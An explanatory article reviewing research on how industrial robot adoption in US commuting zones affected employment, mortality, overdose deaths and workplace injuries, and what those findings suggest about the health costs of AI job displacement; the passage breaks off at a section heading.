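# What studies of industrial robots and mortality imply about the human costs of AI job displacement

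## How researchers measure local exposure to robots

Industrial robots are programmable machine arms that factories use for welding, painting, lifting and similar work. They spread quickly from the 1990s, above all in car plants, and took over tasks that workers had done. Economists and public-health researchers have since asked whether robots caused more death and illness in the places where they took over the most work. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question, because it can take over desk work as well as assembly-line work. If robots caused deaths by eliminating jobs, AI might do the same. But robots might be a poor guide to AI's effects, because they displaced one kind of worker in one period, and most of the evidence on deaths comes from one country.

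*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) found that growing robot use between 1993 and 2007 raised death rates among American men and women aged 45 to 54. No count of robots exists for each town, so researchers estimate how many a place would have acquired given the industries it had. Most of the health research borrows this method from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), a study of jobs and wages. What the health results mean depends a good deal on how the estimate works.

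### What the robot counts include

Nearly all the underlying numbers come from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that surveys robot suppliers every year. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that can be programmed in at least three axes. "Reprogrammable" means that staff can change its motions without rebuilding it, and "multipurpose" means that they can adapt it to a different application. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that this excludes looms, cranes, lifts and conveyor belts, because they serve one purpose or need an operator. Automated warehouse shelving is also excluded. The federation counts a self-driving cart on a factory floor as a service robot, but if the cart carries an arm, it counts the arm as an industrial robot and the cart separately.

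These measures exclude software. If a town lost typists to word processors or cashiers to self-checkout tills, those losses would not appear in its measured exposure. The robot studies therefore cover only a narrow part of automation, but the records for that part are unusually consistent across countries and years.

But the records are incomplete. Suppliers report how many robots they installed or shipped, and for most countries the federation does not observe how many are still running. It estimates that number by adding up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that every robot works for exactly twelve years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that fifteen years might be closer, while Müller expects some of the cheap recent models to last less than five. The error probably matters little for comparisons between American areas, so long as it is similar across industries.

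The gaps in the American data are harder to handle. The federation has US totals from 1993 onwards but no breakdown by industry until 2004, and its "US" figures up to 2010 cover all of North America, although the United States makes up more than 90% of that market. About 30% of the robots in the data have no industry attached, sometimes because the supplier does not know what the customer makes and sometimes because of confidentiality rules. Under the federation's current practice, when fewer than four companies report robots in a category, the statisticians move those robots into an "unspecified" class. Acemoglu and Restrepo allocate the unassigned robots in proportion to the assigned ones, which is reasonable but is still a guess about nearly a third of the stock.

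### From national counts to a local number

The usual unit of analysis is the commuting zone, a group of counties within which most people both live and work. It serves as a stand-in for a local labour market, and 722 of them cover the continental United States. Each zone's exposure to robots is a weighted sum:

*exposure of an area = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's earlier share of the area's jobs) × (robots added nationally per 1,000 workers in that industry)*

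Suppose car making provided 10% of all jobs in one area and 1% in another before the robots came. If carmakers nationally then added 20 robots per 1,000 car workers and no other industry added any, the first area's exposure would be 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 robots per 1,000 workers, and the second's would be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Researchers don't count the robots in either area's factories, so the difference comes entirely from the earlier mix of jobs.

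Economists call this a shift-share measure, or a Bartik measure after the economist Timothy Bartik. It combines local job shares with national shifts in robot use. Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to 19 industries with two refinements. They subtract the robots an industry would have added just by growing, but this correction is small, because 96% of the variation between industries comes from the unadjusted rise in robots per worker. Their main measure also uses job shares from 1970, so that a town whose plants had already replaced workers with early robots in the 1980s does not look less exposed than it was.

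The stock of industrial robots in the United States rose by about one per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007. Many areas had an exposure of between 0.27 and 0.67 robots per 1,000 workers, while parts of the industrial Midwest and Texas had between five and ten. Exposure in Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, was about one robot per 1,000 workers higher than in Omaha, at the 25th. This difference is useful for interpreting the research because nearly every result is given per additional robot per 1,000 workers.

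Firms that install and program robots, known as integrators, cluster in the zones with higher predicted exposure, as one would expect if the robots were there. This is the best available evidence that the predictions track the actual number of robots, but it is indirect and falls well short of a count.

Exposure in this sense describes a place, whereas AI exposure scores are usually assigned to occupations. A nurse in Detroit therefore has the same robot exposure as a welder in Detroit. When a study of this kind reports extra deaths in an area, the people who died may never have worked near a robot.

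### Why European robots enter the calculation

Comparing areas by American robot counts could mislead researchers, because robots and job losses could be correlated without one causing the other. Carmakers might have bought robots because their unions had pushed wages up, and the higher wages might have reduced employment by themselves. Or a slump in Detroit might have changed what firms there bought while also putting people out of work.

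Acemoglu and Restrepo address this with an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that shifts robot use but should have no other connection with the outcome. They use the number of robots that the same industries added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, so their robot adoption should reflect advances in the technology rather than events in the United States. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its adoption seemed a poor guide to American adoption. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) links robot adoption to ageing, because countries short of middle-aged production workers had more reason to develop and buy robots.

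Researchers first calculate exposure using European robot numbers. Each extra robot on this European measure goes with about 1.15 extra robots on the American measure, and employment falls by 0.45 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 1.15 gives the headline estimate of 0.39 points per American robot. Some health papers skip this division and report effects per robot on the European measure, so "one more robot" does not mean quite the same thing in every paper. Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025) skip it in the main analysis of *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* so that they can use years before the American industry data begin.

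The division also relies on limited American data. These data have no industry breakdown before 2004, so Acemoglu and Restrepo scale up the change from 2004 to 2007 to represent fourteen years. Filling the gap another way changes the result only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.40.

For any of this to be causal, one condition has to hold. The places whose industries were adding robots in Europe must not have been suffering from something else at the same time, or already have been on a different path. No test can settle that. Several can embarrass it, and the employment results come through them fairly well:

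- Between 1970 and 1990, before the main wave of robots, employment and wages in the zones that would later be most exposed moved no differently from those elsewhere.
- The industries that added the most robots were increasing their output, which is hard to square with the idea that they were simply dying.
- Within manufacturing, the industries adding robots tended not to be the ones facing Chinese imports, and controlling for those imports leaves the estimate where it was.

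The measure's weak point is its reliance on the car industry. Differences in car employment explain 67% of the variation in exposure between zones, so the comparison is largely between car towns and everywhere else. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects separately and found similar job losses per robot from car plants (0.46 points) and from all other industries (0.37 points), with no statistically detectable difference. This eases the concern, but they concede that their estimates may still be sensitive to other shocks that hit car towns in those years. The concern is greater for deaths, because anything else that raised mortality in the same towns, such as a heavier supply of prescription opioids, could be mistaken for an effect of robots.

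### Jobs and wages

In theory, robots could reduce or increase employment. They take over tasks that people were doing, which lowers the demand for labour, but they also make production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. In the model behind the estimates, the net effect depends on the size of the cost savings, and modest savings mean fewer jobs.

In American areas, the first force was stronger. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other areas. The statistical range for the employment figure is about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The two invented areas differ in exposure by 1.8 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies an employment gap of about 0.7 points, or some 700 jobs for every 100,000 adults.

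Adding up these local estimates across the country overstates the total effect. Robots in Ohio make goods cheaper for people in Oregon, and some of the profits reach shareholders there, but a comparison between areas misses benefits that all areas share. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore use a model of trade between commuting zones to turn the local figures into national ones, which roughly halves the effect. The model needs assumptions from outside the data, for instance that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30% in the tasks it takes over, so they advise more caution with the national numbers.

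| Estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo | Employment rate, per added robot per 1,000 workers | Hourly wages, per added robot per 1,000 workers | Jobs lost per robot | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 1990–2007 | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about 6 | 756,000 if summed |
| National, 1990–2007 | −0.20 points | −0.42% | 3.3 | 400,000 |
| Local, 1990–2014 | −0.25 points | −1.13% | about 4 | 720,000 if summed |
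| National, 1990–2014 | −0.15 points | −0.67% | about 2.3 | 420,000 |

People often mix these figures up. Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that robots have eliminated "as many as 750,000 jobs", which is close to the summed local figure. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*, a review of research on robots and health, gives a range of 420,000 to 720,000, but the two ends measure different things. The lower number allows for benefits elsewhere, which the higher one leaves out. Older numbers also circulate. The 2017 working-paper version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* put the loss at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points of employment and 0.25% to 0.5% of wages. The best single figure for the period that most of the mortality research covers is 400,000 jobs lost, in a country that had added only about 120,000 robots.

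A mortality estimate from the same design likewise gives only the extra deaths in more exposed places relative to less exposed ones. The trade model converts local job losses into national ones, but it does not include deaths. Multiplying a local death rate by the national rise in robots therefore assumes that the rest of the country gained nothing in health from cheaper goods and higher profits. That assumption may be roughly right.

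Machinists, assemblers, welders and other manual workers lost the most jobs, and employment fell more among men than women (0.57 points against 0.34). Yet factories accounted for only 0.16 of the 0.45-point fall on the European measure. Most of the rest came from construction, shops and personal services, where business declined as local incomes fell. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs left the labour force, so they were not counted as unemployed, and more people in exposed areas drew disability and retirement benefits.

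Acemoglu and Restrepo ran the same kind of comparison for computers and other information technology and found no loss of jobs or wages and, if anything, a positive relationship. Their explanation is that most of that technology raised output without taking over whole tasks from people. The robot results therefore describe the effects of a technology that replaced labour in the tasks it took on, and can't be assumed to hold for every new technology. Researchers have to establish case by case whether a given use of AI resembles robots or earlier software in this respect.

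### From lost jobs to health

Robots can reach people's health by several routes, and the routes do not all run in the same direction.

The most obvious link between robots and mortality is money. Penn LDI, summarising the work of O'Brien and colleagues, lists lost employment, lost wages and lost access to health care. The loss of health care is peculiar to the United States, where most employed people get their health insurance through an employer, as Ang and colleagues note, so a worker can lose pay and medical cover on the same day. Countries where cover does not depend on a job lack this link, which is one reason to be cautious about applying American death estimates to them.

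Lost prospects may harm even people who still have a job. Venkataramani, Brigell and colleagues (2016), in *Economic opportunity, health behaviours, and health outcomes in the USA*, argue that looking after one's health is an investment, and that people gain less from it when their prospects are poor. Poor prospects also undermine hope. A nineteen-year-old in a town where the plant has stopped hiring has worse prospects even if no employer has laid anyone off. If worse prospects harm health, studies that follow laid-off workers will miss part of the damage, but studies of whole areas should capture it.

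The decline also spread through exposed areas, where house prices and rents fell and local shops and builders lost business. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* that labour market pressure can raise stress and anxiety even among people not directly affected by robots. *A growing socioeconomic divide* quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who emphasises slow change more than short slumps, and "loss of meaning in the interconnected worlds of work and family life".

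Robots also benefit workers by taking over heavy, repetitive and toxic work, which spares them strained backs, cuts and fumes. Gihleb and colleagues add that robots bring hazards of their own, since many cannot sense a person standing nearby, so even their effect on physical safety was uncertain until it was measured. Of the ways robots affect health, changes in physical safety are the least likely to carry over to AI in offices, where the work was not especially dangerous.

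An area's death rate reflects the sum of these effects, so researchers look at causes of death to tell which of them were at work. The category they use most is deaths of despair, a term from Deaton and the economist Anne Case for deaths from drug overdose, suicide and alcohol-related disease. The term implies that these deaths have a common root in people's worsening lives, which not everyone accepts. *A growing socioeconomic divide* reports that the economist Christopher Ruhm largely rejected the hypothesis, though it faults research of that kind for relying on objective economic indicators and ignoring how people see their own situation. The supply of drugs also matters. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* points to the overprescription of opioids from the late 1990s and the spread of fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, since 2013. It is safest to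 treat "deaths of despair" as a label for three causes of death, without assuming what produced them.

Some papers put deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount that people collectively give up to avoid one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000, the value is $10 million. It prices small risks spread over many people, not any particular person's life. Ang and colleagues attribute 42 additional workplace deaths a year between 1996 and 2010 to robots, and put their cost at between $262 million and $516 million a year. The range comes entirely from the value used for each death, which is about $6 million at the low end and $12 million at the high end.

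## Death records: mortality in US areas that adopted more robots

American death certificates record the age, sex, home county and cause of death of nearly everyone who dies in the country, so deaths are easier to compare between places than illness or distress. O'Brien and colleagues used death records from 1993 to 2007 to study working-age adults. They grouped the deaths by age, sex and cause, and estimated whether each group's death rate rose more in areas more exposed to robots. To separate cause from correlation, they used outside variation in robot adoption, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done in studying jobs.

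### Deaths at ages 45 to 54

The main result is that, among people aged 45 to 54, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths per 100,000 men and about 4 more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI. Its article mistakenly gives the unit as robots per 1,000 *factory* workers. The measure counts all workers in an area, and one robot per 1,000 factory workers would be a far smaller change.

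These numbers are small next to ordinary mortality. Around 2000, a little over 500 in every 100,000 American men of this age died each year, so 8 more deaths is an increase of about 1.5%. Women of the same age died at a little over half the male rate, so their proportional increase is nearly as large. Suppose a commuting zone of half a million people, including 35,000 men aged 45 to 54, gained one more robot per 1,000 workers than a similar zone, which is roughly the gap between Pittsburgh and Omaha. The estimate implies about three more deaths a year among those men. Residents could not have noticed this difference, and researchers can detect it only by comparing hundreds of areas.

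Both figures are central estimates, and the true effects could be much smaller or larger. For job losses, the same kind of comparison gave a range from about half the central estimate to one and a half times it. Deaths within a single age group are rarer than job losses, so there is no reason to expect the mortality estimates to be more precise.

It is hard to believe that job loss alone explains the eight extra deaths. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, one more robot per 1,000 workers left around 500 fewer men in work for every 100,000. If all eight deaths had occurred among those 500, their yearly risk of dying would have risen by 1.6 percentage points, about three times the ordinary risk at that age. This rough calculation may overstate the rise, because some displaced men found worse jobs and so don't appear in the employment figure, and men in their late forties may have lost more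 work than men in general. Even so, either much of the harm reached people who were still employed, as one would expect if a whole area's prospects decline, or the estimate of extra deaths is too high.

The age pattern makes sense because Acemoglu and Restrepo found in their work on ageing that robots substitute for workers aged 36 to 55, and the age group in which deaths rose covers the older half of that range. Deaths are much less common among people in their late thirties, so a similar proportional rise among them would be harder to detect.

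O'Brien and colleagues found evidence of more deaths from drug overdose, suicide, homicide and cardiovascular disease, though the pattern varied with age and sex. They describe these results more cautiously than the overall rise in middle-age mortality, writing that automation "is associated with" them. Homicide and cardiovascular disease fall outside the usual definition of deaths of despair. Deaths from cardiovascular disease might rise if people lost medical cover or lived for years under financial strain, and more homicides suggest harm to the wider community, but the data do not identify the mechanism in either case.

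### What the average rise in exposure implies

Calculating a total effect from an effect per robot requires knowing how many robots the average area gained, and the available figures differ by a factor of two. O'Brien's lecture slides, *Opioid Crisis and Labor Markets*, give a mean rise in exposure of 2.03 robots per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007, and a median of 1.53. But the United States as a whole added only about one robot per 1,000 workers over those years.

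| Rise in robots per 1,000 workers | Extra deaths per 100,000 men aged 45–54 | Extra deaths per 100,000 women aged 45–54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (national rise) | 8 | 4 |
| 1.53 (median in the slides) | 12 | 6 |
| 2.03 (mean in the slides) | 16 | 8 |

The exposure formula divides the national rise among areas according to where each industry's jobs are, so an average weighted by each area's jobs should be near one. The slides do not show how O'Brien weighted the 2.03 average. A simple average would count a small factory town as much as Los Angeles and could easily exceed the national figure. Using job shares from 1970, when manufacturing employed a larger part of the workforce, would also raise the average, as would using robot numbers from Europe, which was adding robots faster.

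If 2.03 is a simple average across places, 16 deaths per 100,000 is the figure for the average place, and the figure for the average American man of that age is closer to 8. If 2.03 and the effect per robot both use European numbers, they can be multiplied, and 16 is right for either the average place or the average person, depending on the weights. The safest reading is 8 to 16 deaths per 100,000 for men and 4 to 8 for women.

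The upper end is already used as a benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) applies the estimate to a rise of two robots per 1,000 workers, reports roughly 16 additional deaths per 100,000 men, and calls the result a "high-severity warning" for places where automation arrives as an unmanaged shock. The arithmetic is correct for an area that gained two robots per 1,000 workers, but the US as a whole gained about half that.

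### The share of overdose deaths linked to robots

O'Brien and colleagues attribute 12% of the *increase* in drug overdose mortality among working-age adults over the period to automation. Penn LDI misreports this as an overall increase of 12% in overdose mortality. Suppose overdose deaths had risen from 5 to 15 per 100,000. Automation would then account for 1.2 of the 10 additional deaths, whereas an overall increase of 12% would mean that deaths rose only from 5 to 5.6.

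A related paper by the same three researchers gives higher shares. *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths*, a summary of that paper from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that automation accounted for nearly one in five overdose deaths among prime-age men in manufacturing counties and one in ten among women there. These figures may be consistent with the 12%, because manufacturing counties had more robots than the rest of the country.

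All of these shares depend on the average rise in exposure as well as on the effect per robot. If the 12% was calculated from an average rise of 2.03 robots per 1,000 workers, but the average person's area gained only one, the share would be closer to 6%. Either way, most of the rise in overdose deaths had other causes.

### Drug, alcohol and suicide deaths from 2005 to 2011

Gihleb and colleagues studied a later period, matching robot exposure to US deaths from drug or alcohol abuse, and to suicides, in each year from 2005 to 2011. They compared each commuting zone with itself over time and removed changes common to the whole country, to test whether a zone's deaths rose more when its exposure rose more.

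The paper reports effects per standard deviation of exposure (a measure of how widely areas differ), which is 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Cause of death | Change per standard deviation of exposure, as % of the average rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or alcohol abuse | +10.5% | about +8% to +13% |
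| Suicide | +2.3% | about −7% to +12% |

Most areas had an increase in robot exposure much smaller than one standard deviation in those years. Average exposure rose by 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers, from 1.34 to 1.71, and Gihleb and colleagues calculate that this raised drug and alcohol deaths by about 3%.

The percentages are safer to use than the absolute numbers. The paper reports an average of 390.6 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, and an effect of 41.4 per 100,000 for each standard deviation. That average cannot be an ordinary yearly death rate, because about 800 Americans per 100,000 died each year from all causes, and overdose rates in the larger counties averaged around 16 per 100,000 in 2010. The suicide average in the same table, 14.5, is about the right size. Perhaps the drug and alcohol figures are in a different unit, in which case the 10.5% still holds. But if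 the category included many deaths that had little to do with drugs or alcohol, the 10.5% would not describe drug and alcohol deaths alone. A figure of 37.8 per 100,000 that has also circulated has the same problem, and it comes from the simpler estimate, which does not use robot adoption in Europe to isolate cause.

The suicide result is only weak evidence against O'Brien and colleagues' finding. Gihleb and colleagues had suicide data for only 542 counties, which gave them less than a third as many observations as they had for drug and alcohol deaths. Their range for suicide runs as high as 12%, so suicides could have risen proportionally as much as drug and alcohol deaths did. They also measured suicides across the whole population, which could hide an increase among middle-aged men. Coroners can't always tell a deliberate overdose from an accidental one, so some suicides were probably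 counted as drug deaths.

Both studies found a rise in drug deaths, but in different years and largely from different industries. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated either mortality analysis with new data, and the 2026 paper that uses the two-robot benchmark takes its figures from the 2022 study. The case that robots raised American mortality therefore rests on two overlapping designs, only one of which covers deaths from all causes.

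### Car plants, electronics and Chinese imports

The measure of robot exposure for 1993 to 2007 depends heavily on the car industry, so other problems in car towns could be mistaken for effects of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo eased this concern about the employment results by looking at other industries separately, but that does not establish that deaths also rose outside car towns.

Gihleb and colleagues offer better evidence on this point. They calculated Rotemberg weights, which show how much each industry contributes to a shift-share estimate. In their period, the weight was 0.04 for cars and 0.78 for electronics, so a link between robots and drug deaths appears even when the comparison barely depends on car plants.

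But their comparison depends heavily on electronics instead, which could cause other problems. To address this, they first allowed areas with more and with less electronics employment to follow different trends, and then removed the electronics sector altogether. The estimated effect on drug and alcohol deaths stayed between 10.4% and 10.6% of the average. The first test is fairly crude because it only divides areas at the midpoint and ignores differences within each half. The second is more persuasive because the estimate was almost the same using only the remaining industries.

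Researchers usually treat commuting zones as independent when they calculate margins of error, but zones with similar industries face the same shocks, even when they are a thousand miles apart. If demand for American electronics falls, electronics towns in Texas and New York both decline, and treating them as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), which applies nearly the same exposure measure to disability claims, cites work by Adão and colleagues on how to correct for this. Gihleb and colleagues checked their results with a method that is more conservative when there are few groups, and the drug and alcohol result held up easily. That check still groups the data by place, so it does not account for places that share an industry, and their range of 8% to 13% is probably too narrow.

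Controlling for competition from Chinese imports, the most obvious rival economic shock, makes little difference to the estimates for employment or for drug and alcohol deaths. The estimated effect on drug and alcohol deaths changed from 10.6% to 10.8% when Gihleb and colleagues controlled for the American decision in 2000 to grant China normal trade relations, which increased the threat from imports much more for some industries than for others. The estimate was also 10.8% when they allowed death rates in areas with more manufacturing to change differently from year to year. This second control is useful because their period includes the recession of 2008 and 2009, when factory towns did badly for reasons unrelated to robots.

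It is harder to separate the effect of robots from that of the long decline of manufacturing as a whole. *Ecological factors associated with suicide mortality among non-Hispanic whites* compared 704 commuting zones and found that each additional standard deviation of manufacturing employment was associated with 7% fewer suicides among men and 12% fewer among women aged 20 to 64. *Decomposing County-Level Working-Age Mortality Trends in the United States* links falling manufacturing employment to higher working-age mortality between 1999–2001 and 2015–2017, with an average contribution of 15 deaths per 100,000 in the rural counties of Tennessee. Both findings are correlations, and neither isolates the effect of robots.

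If the robot estimates picked up some of this wider decline, they would overstate the deaths per robot, but they would still be evidence that losing factory work is dangerous. The error is less serious for anyone interested in AI, because they need to know what happens when people lose their work more than which machine replaced them. It would matter a great deal to anyone multiplying deaths per robot by a number of robots to estimate total deaths.

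### Earlier trends, migration and chance findings

If death rates were already rising in the areas that later adopted more robots, the rise after adoption might just continue that earlier trend. The employment results passed a test for this problem. Gihleb and colleagues ran a similar test for US workplace injuries, which those results also passed, but they did not run one for deaths. Jobs and deaths can follow different paths, so the employment test is only partly reassuring about mortality.

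A test of earlier trends can detect a problem that was already under way, but not one that began at the same time as the robots. American doctors began overprescribing opioids in the late 1990s, in the middle of the period that O'Brien and colleagues studied. Even if death rates in different areas moved in parallel until 1993, opioids could have made them diverge afterwards.

Migration could also inflate the estimates. A death rate divides deaths by the number of people living in a place, so if healthier workers left when a plant stopped hiring, the rate among those who stayed would rise even if robots had caused no deaths. Neither study follows individuals, so we can't tell whether the same people became sicker or the mix of residents changed. Migration is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since people in their late forties and early fifties move less than the young.

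A study that divides deaths by age, sex and cause runs many tests, and some will look significant by chance. Four age groups, two sexes and six causes, for instance, make 48 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of these would look significant even if robots had no effect. This is a good reason to be sceptical of a single result, such as a rise in homicide in one age group, particularly if nobody predicted it beforehand.

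It is a weaker objection to the main findings. The rise in deaths from all causes appears in both sexes and at the ages when robots were most likely to take people's work. The rise in drug deaths appears again in the second study, where Gihleb and colleagues tested only a few outcomes and found an effect about seven times its standard error. Even if the true standard error were twice as large, the result would comfortably pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The findings for homicide and heart disease have no such support, and the finding for suicide has some.

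### Opioid supply as a rival explanation

The most serious alternative explanation is the "supply-side hypothesis" described in *Deaths of despair in England, 2014–2022*, which holds that the availability and lethality of intoxicants, above all prescription opioids, matter more than hopelessness or economic decline. On this view, deaths were concentrated where the pills were available. Christopher Ruhm is the best-known critic of the economic explanation, and O'Brien and colleagues cite his *Drivers of the fatal drug epidemic*.

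Opioid supply could account for the robot results only if it rose more in areas with more robot exposure. This is plausible because factory work injures backs and shoulders, and towns with many injured workers might have attracted more opioid prescribing whether or not their employers adopted robots. Using European robot numbers does not remove this problem, because the measure still assigns the most exposure to areas with certain industries. If those industries also led to more opioid prescriptions, the estimates still mix the effects of robots with those of opioid supply.

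Researchers can address this by controlling for how many opioids doctors prescribed in each area, but that could understate the effect of robots. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, a review of research on the overdose epidemic, reports that higher unemployment goes with more opioid prescribing. If some people who lost their jobs to robots then obtained more opioids, those prescriptions are part of how robots did harm, and controlling for them would remove that part of the effect.

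O'Brien and colleagues examined supply in another way and found that automation had a larger effect on overdose deaths in areas with more prescription opioids per person. The effect also depended on state policies. The natural interpretation is that job loss and drug supply both contributed: lost work made people more likely to misuse drugs, and the abundant supply made that misuse more deadly. But the result doesn't prove this, because the same pattern could appear without any effect of robots if areas more exposed to robots also had more dangerous drugs in ways that prescription counts miss.

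A surge in opioid supply should have little effect on deaths from homicide or heart disease, but O'Brien and colleagues found that both rose with automation. These increases would be strong evidence that opioid supply is not the whole explanation, but no other study has confirmed them. Among specific causes of death, the link with automation is best supported for drug deaths, which are also the deaths that opioid supply could most easily explain.

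Broader research on drugs and the economy does not settle the matter either. Natali, Dewatripont and colleagues (2023), in *Prescription opioids and economic hardship in France*, describe the American findings as mixed, especially on whether hardship leads to opioid use or the reverse. The review of the overdose epidemic reaches a firmer conclusion, citing several studies of sudden, outside shocks to employment as relatively good evidence that losing work opportunities contributes to overdose deaths. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, which does not rely on estimates of robot numbers, also found more opioid deaths after car plants shut.

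Robots likely contributed to overdose deaths but are unlikely to have been a main cause. Whether their share was 12% or 6%, opioid supply could still explain most of the epidemic. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because any unmeasured difference in drug supply between factory towns and other places would bias the estimate.

If job loss kills more people where opioids are abundant, the figure of 8 deaths per 100,000 men partly reflects American prescribing around 2000. The same loss of work would probably have killed fewer people in a country where doctors prescribed fewer opioids. It could kill more where fentanyl has replaced pills, because relapsing or trying opioids for the first time is more dangerous there.

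## Injury, hospital, disability and survey records in the United States

Death certificates record only the worst outcomes. Employers' injury logs, hospital files, disability applications and household surveys cover many more people. Some of these measures worsened along with the death rate, but others improved, which suggests that robots had benefits as well as harms.

### Injuries at work

The clearest improvement is in workplace injuries. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal safety regulator, used to collect injury figures from about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly larger sites in hazardous industries. Gihleb and colleagues matched these figures to robot exposure for 2005 to 2011. The average site had 7.1 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (1.34 robots per 1,000 workers) lowered that rate by about 1.2 injuries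 (95% range 0.5 to 1.8), or 16%.

The fall came from factories, where the rate dropped by 1.75 injuries per 100 workers, or 28%. Transport, retail and services showed no detectable change. This is what one would expect if robots were responsible, because very few are used outside manufacturing.

Each of these rates divides a site's injuries by the hours its own staff worked, so cutting jobs does not automatically lower it. The rate would fall if robots took over the most dangerous work, which is the explanation Gihleb and colleagues favour. In support, they find that the share of people in very physical occupations fell by 6.3% for each standard deviation increase in robot exposure. Closures of dangerous plants can't explain much of the result, because comparing each workplace with itself over time gives nearly the same estimate.

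Ang and colleagues also found an association between more robots and fewer injuries, using a government survey of employers in 33 states from 1996 to 2010. A 10% increase in robots was associated with 0.9% fewer nonfatal injuries. They put the equivalent figure from Gihleb and colleagues at 2.1%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

Neither study found a fall in injuries serious enough to keep people off work. The improvement came from milder cases, such as those where an employer temporarily moves someone to lighter duties. Underreporting could also explain this pattern, because workers who fear for their jobs may stop reporting injuries that are easy to hide, such as sprains and cuts, while serious ones like a crushed hand still get recorded.

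Hospital records suggest that under-reporting doesn't fully explain the lower injury counts, because employers don't compile these records. Ang and colleagues found that 10% more robots were associated with 2.4% fewer hospital stays for injuries. The records don't show whether an injury happened at work, but the estimate was similar (1.9% fewer) for patients with private insurance, most of whom would have had it through a job.

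### Deaths at work

By contrast, Ang and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in robots raised deaths from workplace accidents by 1.3%, from an average of 4.4 a year per 100,000 full-time workers. The increase was concentrated among men, and among workers aged 45 to 54 and over 65.

This finding is much less certain than the one on injuries. With no control variables, the estimated effect is about half as large and only borderline significant. Controlling only for each state's demographic mix shrinks it further, and it loses significance. The effect becomes clear only after the researchers also control for economic conditions, such as unemployment and the share of jobs in manufacturing, which robots themselves affect.

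Direct robot accidents also seem unlikely to explain these deaths. Close to 60% of the additional deaths involved vehicles, and under 5% involved tools and equipment. Deaths involving machinery, the category most likely to include robot accidents, did not detectably rise. Ang and colleagues cite a search of accident narratives that identified only 41 robot-related deaths nationwide between 1992 and 2017. They note that the search terms were incomplete, but the true number would have to be many times higher for direct accidents to explain the estimate.

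Some people who lost factory jobs may have taken up driving or other work with a higher risk of death. Automation would then have caused the deaths, but not through accidents with robots. Alternatively, the states that gained the most robots may have differed in some other way, which is hard to rule out with only 33 states.

### The cost calculation

Ang and colleagues weigh the injuries avoided against the additional deaths and conclude that robots produced a net benefit at work.

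| Step | Nonfatal injuries | Deaths at work |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers on the yearly rate | −0.261 per 100 workers | +0.332 per 100,000 workers |
| Multiply by the rise in exposure, 1996–2010 (1.35 robots) | −0.35 per 100 | +0.45 per 100,000 |
| Multiply by 141.4 million workers | −498,000 | +634 |
| Divide by 15 years | −33,000 a year | +42 a year |
| Multiply by the value of each case | $57,400 each, so $1.9 billion saved | $6.2–12.3 million each, so $262–516 million lost |

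On these figures, the deaths offset 14% to 27% of the benefit. The $57,400 is an estimate of what people would pay to avoid an injury. Counting only medical bills and indirect costs such as hiring replacements, at $32,900 per injury, reduces the saving to $1.1 billion, and the deaths then offset 24% to 47% of it.

The division by 15 looks like a mistake. The rates in the first row are already yearly, so the third row gives the difference in a single year once exposure has risen by the full amount. The estimates therefore imply that by 2010 there were about 498,000 fewer injuries and 634 more deaths per year than if robot exposure had stayed at its 1996 level. If robots accumulated steadily, a typical year in the period had about half that effect. The division doesn't change the ratio of costs to benefits, because it applies to both columns, but it makes the figure of 42 deaths a year far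 too low if the underlying estimate is right.

Gihleb and colleagues also divide by seven years, and estimate about 73,000 fewer injuries a year, worth about $1.7 billion. The division lowers their total, but they also apply an injury rate from hazardous workplaces to all 153.5 million people who worked in 2011, including office staff, which raises it.

The calculation covers only what happens at work, which is a larger problem for any claim of net benefit. It leaves out mental illness, as Ang and colleagues acknowledge, as well as overdoses, suicides and other deaths at home. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers caused 8 additional deaths per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and 4 per 100,000 women of the same age. The United States had about 18.5 million men and 19 million women in that age group in 2000, so the estimate implies around 2,200 additional deaths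 a year. At the same values per life, those deaths would cost $14 billion to $28 billion.

For a fair comparison, the workplace figures should also cover a single year at the end of the period. In that year, the avoided injuries would be worth $16 billion to $29 billion, and the workplace deaths would cost $4 billion to $8 billion. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and measure exposure differently, but it shows that deaths outside work could cancel the entire benefit.

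### Hospital stays by age

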